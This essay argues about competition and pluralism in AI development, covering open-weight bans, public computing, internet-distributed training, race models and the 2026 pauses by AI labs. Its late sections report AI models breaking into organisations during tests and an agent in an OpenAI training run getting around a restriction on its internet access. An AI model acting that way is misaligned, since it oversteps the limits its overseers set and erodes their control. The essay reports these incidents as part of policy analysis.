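A government can make open models harder to use without taking away anyone's copy. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reported that after the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list and making American companies liable for hosting their models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that in November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

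Such measures could work even if no court enforced them. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Hospitals are regulated and their lawyers are cautious, so the hospital network might feel obliged to give up the Chinese model even if a programmer could keep using it at home.

### The open-weights letter

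The talk of a ban led to an unusual alliance. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter in favour of open models on 24 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The August list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is longer and includes Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

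The signatories make a largely pluralist case. They argue that open weights create competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They think a few closed models would leave everyone exposed to a few points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition because defenders need capable models too.

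David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West had argued nearly the opposite before the letter existed. *Open (For Business)* (2023) found that companies used the word "open" in confusing ways, often as aspiration or marketing. They published a revised version in *Nature*, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but deny that it does much to reduce concentration by itself, because a few companies still have the computing power, the data, the paid labour that refines a model, and the routes to customers.

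They also explain how a dominant firm can gain by giving something away. Meta created PyTorch, free software that most AI researchers now use to build models. Outsiders who improve it do unpaid work that Meta can use, and engineers arrive at Meta already trained on its tools. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a popular model can get others to build products around its designs.

The list of signatories fits this argument. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the machines. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the big signatories have business interests in open models and that many want to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a New York Times report that both companies were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI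 had signed the letter.

The signatories are right about the model layer, even if their argument is self-interested. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines is less dependent on any developer, whatever Nvidia earns from it. This does not refute Widder and her colleagues, whose claim is about who holds power in the industry. The letter offers little on that question. It asks policymakers to avoid early restrictions on open models and to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, but it does not ask the signatories to share control of their chips or clouds, or to commit to releasing anything.

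The interests of companies that release open models can also change quickly. According to RedMonk, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, doubted in late 2025 that a company would give away a model it had spent billions on. A year later, Amazon gave away its model Ergo. RedMonk, whose customers include Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, calls open weights a tactic rather than a business model. Chinese releases may also depend on politics, since the Chinese government supports AI companies through an $8 billion fund.

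### Public computing

Governments can supply some of the computing that open weights don't provide. Garrido-Merchán counts the US national research resource and Europe's EuroHPC among the institutions that pool publicly funded computing. Their methods differ considerably.

The National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 under the US National Science Foundation. By mid-2025 it had given more than 400 research teams access to computers, data or models. One common estimate of its early capacity is 3.77 exaflops, or roughly 5,000 H100 chips. The expert group that designed the resource had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot operated on much less. Nvidia donated about $30 million in technology and services, and Microsoft donated $20 million in cloud credits, so researchers who wanted independence from large companies still relied partly on their donations.

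CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A California law signed in September 2025 set up a group to design this public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and to report by the start of 2027. The law provided no money for chips, and even the planning depended on funding from the legislature.

By October 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres that give start-ups, small companies and researchers time on public supercomputers, often free, along with technical help. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The Latvian company Tilde won two million chip-hours on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with AMD chips, and used them to train a 30-billion-parameter model focused on smaller European languages. Most grants are far smaller. The middle tier for companies goes up to 50,000 chip-hours, which is enough to adapt a model but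 far too little to train a large one.

India subsidises private computing instead of building its own. By late 2025, suppliers in the programme had offered more than 38,000 chips of various kinds, at an average price to users of about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. The government pays up to 40 per cent of the cost. It granted one start-up, Sarvam, the use of 4,096 H100s. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have limited the programme by capping India's imports of advanced chips, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before it took effect.

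The most open result so far is Apertus, a model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and the methods for rebuilding the training data, which left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. Outsiders can therefore check what the model learned from, which they cannot do with Kimi K3. On general language tests, the larger version did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier.

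None of these programmes comes close to SpaceX's first Memphis data centre, with its 300,000 or so H100-equivalents:

| Public resource | Approximate number of chips | Share of the Memphis data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Computers used to train Apertus | 4,096 | 1.4% |
| US research resource, early pilot | 5,000 H100-equivalents | 1.7% |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 8% |
| India's subsidised chips | 38,000 | 13%, if each counts as one H100 |

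Training the larger Apertus model took about six million chip-hours. If the work could be spread perfectly across its chips, the Memphis data centre would finish it in 20 hours, and would use up a European grant of 50,000 chip-hours in ten minutes. The public machines also have to serve climate scientists, physicists and hundreds of other users.

Public computing can still give outsiders important abilities. A university can use it to test a company's claims about its model, train a model for a language with few paying customers, or keep enough skilled people to advise a government. None of these needs a frontier data centre. A state that wanted its own alternative to frontier models would have to spend far more. The EU seems to have reached that conclusion, since it plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

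The people who use public computers also depend on the state. An allocation committee chooses which projects run, and a legislature decides each year whether to fund the program. In spring 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand research grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, after the Trump administration changed its priorities. A researcher who used the national resource to study government surveillance would have good reason to worry about losing access.

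### What the New Delhi Declaration promises

Most countries have no large public computer to allocate. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was meant to benefit these countries, and governments there discussed a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Ninety states, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's 19 February declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

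The endorsers committed themselves to very little. They "take note" of the charter as a voluntary and non-binding framework. It is meant to promote access to foundational AI resources, support innovation suited to local needs and make AI ecosystems more resilient, all "while respecting national laws". At the United Nations, whose language diplomats tend to borrow, taking note of a document expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The declaration specifies no amount of computing power, sets no deadline and creates no body to check progress, so a country could share nothing without breaching it.

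The reference to national laws matters because those laws include export controls. In November 2026 the United States issued new rules to stop China from using advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Both countries had endorsed the declaration, yet nine months after the summit one was restricting the other's access to foundational AI resources without violating the text. The United States may have good security reasons, but the rules show that a government that rents chips abroad instead of buying them can still have its access restricted by the country that supplies them.

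The declaration may still help countries find partners, and its endorsers recognised or noted several shared collections of tools and successful projects. An agreement that gave poorer countries some power would need to be more specific. It might reserve a number of chip-hours for them over a fixed period and let them appeal to someone if the supplier stopped providing the computing time.

### Training over the internet

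Volunteers and small companies could in principle train models by combining their own machines, without renting from cloud companies or relying on governments. The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary large-scale training, each machine processes different text, calculates how the model's weights should change, and sends the result to the others. All the machines then make the same combined change and start the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every machine must send 20 gigabytes per step. That takes 160 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second, while the calculation itself may take only a few seconds. Data centres shorten the delay with special cables that are hundreds of times faster.

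Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange much less in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps without contacting the others. It then sends only the difference between the weights it started with and those it ended with. If θ stands for the shared weights and θᵢ for the copy that group i has trained, the new shared weights for k groups are roughly

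θ − η × (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ)

where η sets how far to move. When η is 1, this is a plain average of the copies. The real method also adds momentum, so that the shared model keeps moving in directions that earlier rounds agreed on. The 20 gigabytes now travel once every 500 steps, which comes to about a third of a second per step. In the researchers' experiments, eight groups trained this way did as well as machines that exchanged everything at each step. Later projects compress the differences too.

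The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this in late 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on machines in several countries. In 2025 it used scattered machines again for the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2, but only to further train an open model from Alibaba. One of the largest such runs to start from scratch is Covenant-72B, which a group called Templar completed in early 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Anyone with suitable machines could join, and about 20 participants took part at a time. The model performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

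Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, by a standard rule of thumb that multiplies parameters by tokens by six. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶, about a thousand times as many, though it labels this estimate speculative. Apertus, which was trained in one building, took about 13 times as many as Covenant-72B.

Fewer people can also take part than "anyone" suggests. With this method each participant has to hold the whole model, so the Covenant contributors each ran eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a machine that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Someone also has to write the software, choose the data and reject faulty or malicious contributions. Prime Intellect built its next model, INTELLECT-3, from another Chinese open model, using 512 chips in a single cluster. It could still coordinate scattered machines, but evidently found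 a single site more practical for that job.

Outsiders will be able to do more as training becomes more efficient. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a projection that the cost of reaching a given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. This greatly helps a group that needs a good translation model, but it may not help one that hopes to counterbalance OpenAI, because the largest companies can use the same improvements. More efficient training also makes it harder for governments to see who is training what, and therefore harder to restrain dangerous projects.

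### Do decentralised systems stay decentralised?

Older decentralised systems give some idea of what might happen if distributed AI became popular. Mastodon is a social network of independent servers that pass posts to one another, and anyone can start a server. In *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019), Aravindh Raman and colleagues found that the largest 5 per cent of servers had about 90 per cent of the users. Three hosting networks, including Amazon's, carried almost two-thirds of all users, so someone who chose a small server to avoid large companies could easily have ended up on Amazon's machines.

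Bitcoin became concentrated for a different reason. Its miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record, and each miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the computing power. With about 144 blocks produced a day, a miner with one hundred-thousandth of the power would win about once every 700 days but have to pay for electricity throughout. Miners therefore join pools that share the rewards, and the pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into a block. Adem Efe Gencer and colleagues found in *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (2018) that the four largest Bitcoin operations together had more than half of the mining power.

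Miners can at least change pools within minutes, and this has restrained the operators. In June 2014 one pool, GHash.IO, reached about half of all mining capacity, enough to threaten Bitcoin's transaction record. Miners left after a public outcry, and the operator promised to stay below 40 per cent. But changing pools doesn't change who owns the machines. Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar estimated in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2021) that the top 10 per cent of miners had 90 per cent of the capacity, and that about 50 miners had close to half.

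Email is the oldest of the three, and any organisation may still run its own server. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Enze Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that Google handled mail for more than a quarter of popular internet domains and Microsoft for about a tenth. The share of domains that ran their own mail fell from about 12 per cent to 8 per cent in four years. Filtering spam is tedious, and large providers do it better because they see more spam.

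Avoiding a dominant provider has limited value when most other people still use it. Benjamin Mako Hill, a researcher who had run his own mail server for years, checked his archive in 2014 and found that Google had delivered more than half of the messages he had replied to each year since 2010. Google had copies of his correspondence because his friends used Gmail. Google's size also lets it set rules for people who are not its customers. Since February 2024, it has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove their identity and let recipients unsubscribe. These requirements are sensible, and Yahoo introduced similar ones, but small providers had no say in them.

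Hosts of open AI models could be easy or hard to leave, depending on what customers store with them. A customer who sends questions to a host and stores nothing there can switch quickly, as a miner can redirect machines to another pool the same afternoon. Switching is harder if the customer's agent keeps its memory, permissions and fine-tuned weights on the host's system, much as it is hard to change an email address after giving it to every acquaintance for 15 years. The hospital network could rent chips and still switch hosts easily if it kept its adapted weights, test cases and patient records in its own storage.

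## Does having many developers make restraint harder?

Pluralism may protect people from a dominant AI developer and still leave them worse off. One company can stop work on a dangerous model on its own, but ten companies have to agree to stop and then check that nobody is cheating. If nine hold back and the tenth still builds the model, the nine have lost customers without preventing it. Each company can foresee this, so each has less reason to hold back.

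Developers may cut corners because they fear losing to rivals. Even without that fear, a well-meaning developer may misjudge a danger that all the others see. And once enough people can use a dangerous technology, one of them may want to cause a disaster.

### A race in which safety costs speed

A race dynamic is the pressure to hurry or skimp on safety because someone else may get there first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it as a contest between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety effort s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

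A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that abandons safety altogether gains one point. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that point will seldom change the winner, but if they range from 0 to 1, it can make up for almost any lack of skill.

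Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety effort by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But its own AI becomes more likely to fail, which costs it ε times its 1/n chance of winning. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

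With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60 per cent. Each of the five gains as much from edging ahead as each of the two would, but its own recklessness is less likely to cause a disaster.

If every team's capability is public, only the gap between the best two teams matters. Say the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety level below 0.2, which gives it at most a 0.2 chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.4 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, so its expected payoff is also 0.2. A safety level of 0.4 is therefore the highest the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Extra teams tend to narrow the gap between the top two,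 which forces the leader to take more risk.

When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak ones gamble. An extra team makes everyone compete harder, but it also makes a weak winner less likely. If skill matters enough, the second effect is larger and the extra team makes the race safer. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

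| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The present race is probably closest to the bottom row, since public tests rank the leading models and the top two were nearly tied in September 2026. But developers keep some models to themselves, so they know less about one another than that row assumes. Knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous, which is awkward for pluralists, who usually favour openness. Armstrong and colleagues note, though, that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

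How much extra teams matter depends on several of the model's assumptions. The model treats each new team as equally likely to be the best. But a newcomer known to be weak would not change the gap between the top teams, so a hundred small developers of translation models would add nothing to the danger. The model also gives second place no value, which exaggerates the pressure if the runner-up can still sell a good product. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which understates the danger if several teams end up with powerful AI. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who could punish recklessness.

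Enmity is as important as the number of teams. In the first case in the table, the same five teams would take full precautions if enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Of these, pluralists need to resist only merging.

### Would one Western project race less?

Forethought adds some ways competition could improve safety that the racing model leaves out. Competitors may look for faults in each other's systems, or publish safety research to seem more responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. The imaginary hospital network can check whether a triage agent ranks old cases correctly, but it cannot judge how well the developer protects its weights from theft. Competition is therefore more likely to improve the agent's accuracy than the security of its weights.

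Merging the Western projects would end the race between companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Governments could instead restrain several separate companies through regulation. The effect of a merger on the race with China is less clear. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response, and American politicians who had justified a merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to stop racing.

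Merging American AI projects into one could also either strengthen or weaken security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target and might be targeted earlier. Forethought expects that the model weights would be harder to steal but that spies would try harder, and it does not know which effect would be larger. It tentatively guesses that a merger would do little to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, because the race with China would intensify. If that is right, restraint depends more on the number of rival states than on the number of American companies.

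### When one honest mistake is enough

Developers could do harm even if they felt no enmity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but must estimate whether an action would help. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person in effect decides for the group. For example, in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting. Many other people could have done the same, but one person who thought a few rabbits could do little harm was enough.

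In their model, an action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If F gives the probability that an error falls below a certain size, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly favours a harmful action is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. The chance rises for the same reason as it does with five regulators who can each grant permission, although here the cause is error rather than corruption.

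The model fits open-weight releases, which are irreversible, better than it fits controlled services. Real developers are also unlikely to make independent errors, because they hire from the same universities and run many of the same tests. Ten developers may therefore amount to three or four separate judgements. This makes a lone reckless release less likely, but if one developer overlooks a danger, the others may also miss it.

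The curse can work in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A pause in AI development has the same weakness if it depends on every leading developer taking part, because the one who sees least value in it can prevent it.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people share their reasoning before they act, and that each person be more cautious when more others could act. In one example, a person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if one other person could also act, and above 1 if three others could. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, add that people can defer to a law or a group decision even while they think it is wrong. They point out that even a rule letting the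 tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action. The tallest person would be no wiser than the others, though, and nobody would correct his mistakes.

Critics doubt that the curse is much of a guide to history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that the historical record does not clearly support conformity. Many useful discoveries and disclosures began with someone who ignored the majority. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the curse does not afflict every group, since people who know they may be wrong can allow for it. That is true, but to allow for it properly they need some idea of how many others could act, and developers may not know about each other's secret projects. The safest lesson for pluralists is to leave decisions with many separate actors unless mistakes would be irreversible, in which case wider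 agreement should be required.

### A technology that anyone could misuse

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs had been easy to make, the method would have become public sooner or later, and governments might have ended up confiscating glass and batteries.

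Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global problems when national security is at stake. People also have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

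Suppose one person in ten million would make and use a bomb if they could. If all 8 billion people could make one, about 800 would try. If only 8,000 specialists could, and they were no more dangerous than anyone else, the chance that even one would try would be less than one in a thousand. Spreading access to a technology like this is a mistake.

Limiting access would not remove every danger that Bostrom describes. He imagines that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed another ten years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get a bomb first. In this case the danger comes from the few who have access, and removing it would require an agreement between them.

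Bostrom's general remedies are far more effective policing and global governance, which in some cases would mean watching everyone all the time. A body able to do that could interfere with anyone at will, so the remedy could bring about the domination that pluralists fear. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. This applies structured access to biology, and it limits one dangerous ability without giving anybody control over other parts of people's lives.

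### Arming the defenders

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer born in Egypt under a dictatorship, thinks such fears rest on misclassifying AI. In *Plural AI*, a November interview, Naam (2026) compares AI to the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone rather than to nuclear weapons. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI wanted full control over printing because it could spread serious evils as well as useful books. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear printing, but only because it threatened the Church.

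He argues on practical grounds that broad access lets people find and repair faults in their own software. He thinks attackers will gain at first because they adapt faster, but he expects defenders to win in the long run. He adds that many attackers already trick closed commercial models into helping them, so a ban on open models would not stop them. The July attack on Hugging Face supports both points, since closed models carried it out and an open one helped the defenders.

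Software is a favourable case, however, because engineers can write a fix once and install it everywhere within weeks. Broad access would do much less against an engineered virus. The argument that OpenAI's founders made in 2015 had the same weakness.

Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". He does not say here what evidence would lead him to believe this. The words "by itself" also exclude the case where a person uses a model to make a weapon, which is closer to Bostrom's main worry.

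In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict access. He argues that a century of history shows the danger of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments. The historical point is strong, but if restrictions wait for proof, they may come after someone has irreversibly released a dangerous model. A defender of Naam can fairly answer that an all-powerful controller might be just as permanent. Naam's choice between one supreme AI and access for almost everyone also leaves out the option of several supervised developers. In the interview, however, he calls competition between closed developers a substantial improvement on a single laboratory.

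In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin answered by proposing to change the order in which technologies are developed. Supporters of his approach, "d/acc" or defensive acceleration, would speed up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power, such as better air filters, early detection of disease and secure software. This is the most useful of the replies because it treats the balance between attack and defence as something people can alter. Its weakness is timing, since an air filter protects a school only after someone has paid for it and installed it.

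Buterin thought this might not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested a reserve measure that could cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would run only if three international bodies all signed a permission every week. One permission would cover every machine, so the bodies could not single out a company they disliked, but any one of them could still stop all the machines by refusing to sign.

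Some defenders of pluralism also argue that having many AIs lets people learn from mistakes. If a single AI ran everything, its makers would have to get its values right the first time. With many AIs of similar strength, people could study a faulty one while the others contained it, as long as attack was not much easier than defence. Winning the race would also matter less to developers, because the runner-up would lose sales rather than everything.

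Buterin's worry that a small lead could become a large one applies here too. If a new model takes four months to train and the nearest rival is two months behind, the rival reaches the leader's present level before the leader finishes its next model. If AI cut the training time to two weeks, the leader could train four new models, each building on the last, in those two months. So the argument is fairly good while training remains slow, but it could fail when developers automate their own research.

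### Losing control without a dominant actor

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power even if no AI developer ever became dominant. They observe that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions that keep relying on people will lose ground to those that don't.

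The hospital network might keep enough nurses to overrule its triage agent, while a neighbouring network dismisses most of its nurses and charges insurers less. The careful network would lose contracts until it did the same. After a few years neither could run an emergency department without AI, though nobody had planned this and each could choose among ten suppliers. In Bostrom's terms, many actors create this danger together through small choices, each with an ordinary incentive.

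Nobody has dominated the nurses or the patients under the neo-republican definition, because domination requires an agent and a competitive market is not one. Plural access could therefore do everything its defenders promise without preventing this loss of control. It might even speed up the loss, since a monopolist can afford to keep more staff than it needs, while a firm with ten competitors may not be able to.

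Kulveit and colleagues do not show how fast this would happen, and people would still have some ways to resist it. Voters could require a minimum number of nurses in every emergency department, so that careful hospitals would not have to match careless ones. People could also own shares in the companies that replace them. These measures would work best if people adopted them early, while governments still depended on their work and taxes.

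### The letter and the pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 provide a rough test of whether competing developers can hold back. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its first signatories came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The letter soon had 1,171 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a pause would need, but did not ask for a pause itself.

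The companies then stopped some of their work, separately and mostly after accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

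On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models. The argument is reasonable for dangers that a company can remove by waiting, such as weak security around its own model, but it does not address a danger that a rival creates in the meantime.

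OpenAI stopped more of its work in late September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. It paused nearly all training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic moved it from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

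### What rivals did when another paused

The other developers mostly carried on:

| Who paused | What rivals did around the same time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Meta released Muse Glimmer, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a test version of V4 Flash |
| Anthropic, over the summer | OpenAI restarted its largest training run and began to roll out GPT-6 Astra |
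| OpenAI, from late September | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic, from November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google released Hydrogen and Neon |

The companies must have prepared these releases well in advance, so the dates do not prove that anyone sped up to exploit a rival's pause. Still, no published account shows a company stopping because another had stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work over the summer, but each was dealing with its own accidents.

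The developers that paused kept selling too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to start pretraining. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and by 19 November Mowshowitz was discussing its successor in *AI #195*.

These pauses contradict the simplest version of the objection, that no competitor will ever stop alone. They also show how little a competitor may be willing to give up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair, since six weeks is almost as long as the typical leading model stays in first place. But *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research continued during the delay. It also reports that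 Anthropic was moving more than a hundred people to safety and security work.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It adds that the delay was already in a document Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The article accepts that the delay was real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Securities law thus gave outsiders some assurance, which a promise on a company's website could not, but it did not require Anthropic to wait.

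Rivals can trust a pause only if they agree on what to measure. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores and urged others to do the same, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A score of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Developers could, for example, agree to lower the score by no more than a set amount each year. They would have to test their models on the same hidden text, and later training could still make a model much better at a task without changing its score.

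One kind of restraint did spread. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of evaluators inside the company, following the promise Altman made in September. This looks like Forethought's race to the top. Evaluators reduce a developer's privacy but need not slow it down, which may be why a rival copied them and not the pauses.

Amodei now wants the law to require more restraint than companies will adopt on their own. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his five principles, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, but wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. If developers took 120 days to produce each new model and could do nothing useful while they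 waited, the voluntary rule would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent and the legal one by 50 to 75 per cent. The difference gives some idea of how much competition discourages Anthropic from waiting longer on its own, though the company may also have asked for more than it expects to get.

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. The two leading rivals now publicly agree that somebody should set a limit. Pluralists should still scrutinize any limit the leading companies set for themselves, since companies that agree to slow down could also use the agreement to keep newcomers out.

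### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

A law that bound every American developer would not bind Chinese ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks safety probably requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it can if talks fail. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

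ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some reason to think that the United States has more room to slow down than this suggests. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Followers can train on a leader's outputs, copy its proven methods, and recruit or spy. When the leader slows down, they have less to copy and slow down too. If these estimates are right, they weaken the racing model's assumption that each team's capability is independent of the others'. They are less relevant when two leaders are level, since neither depends as much on following the other.

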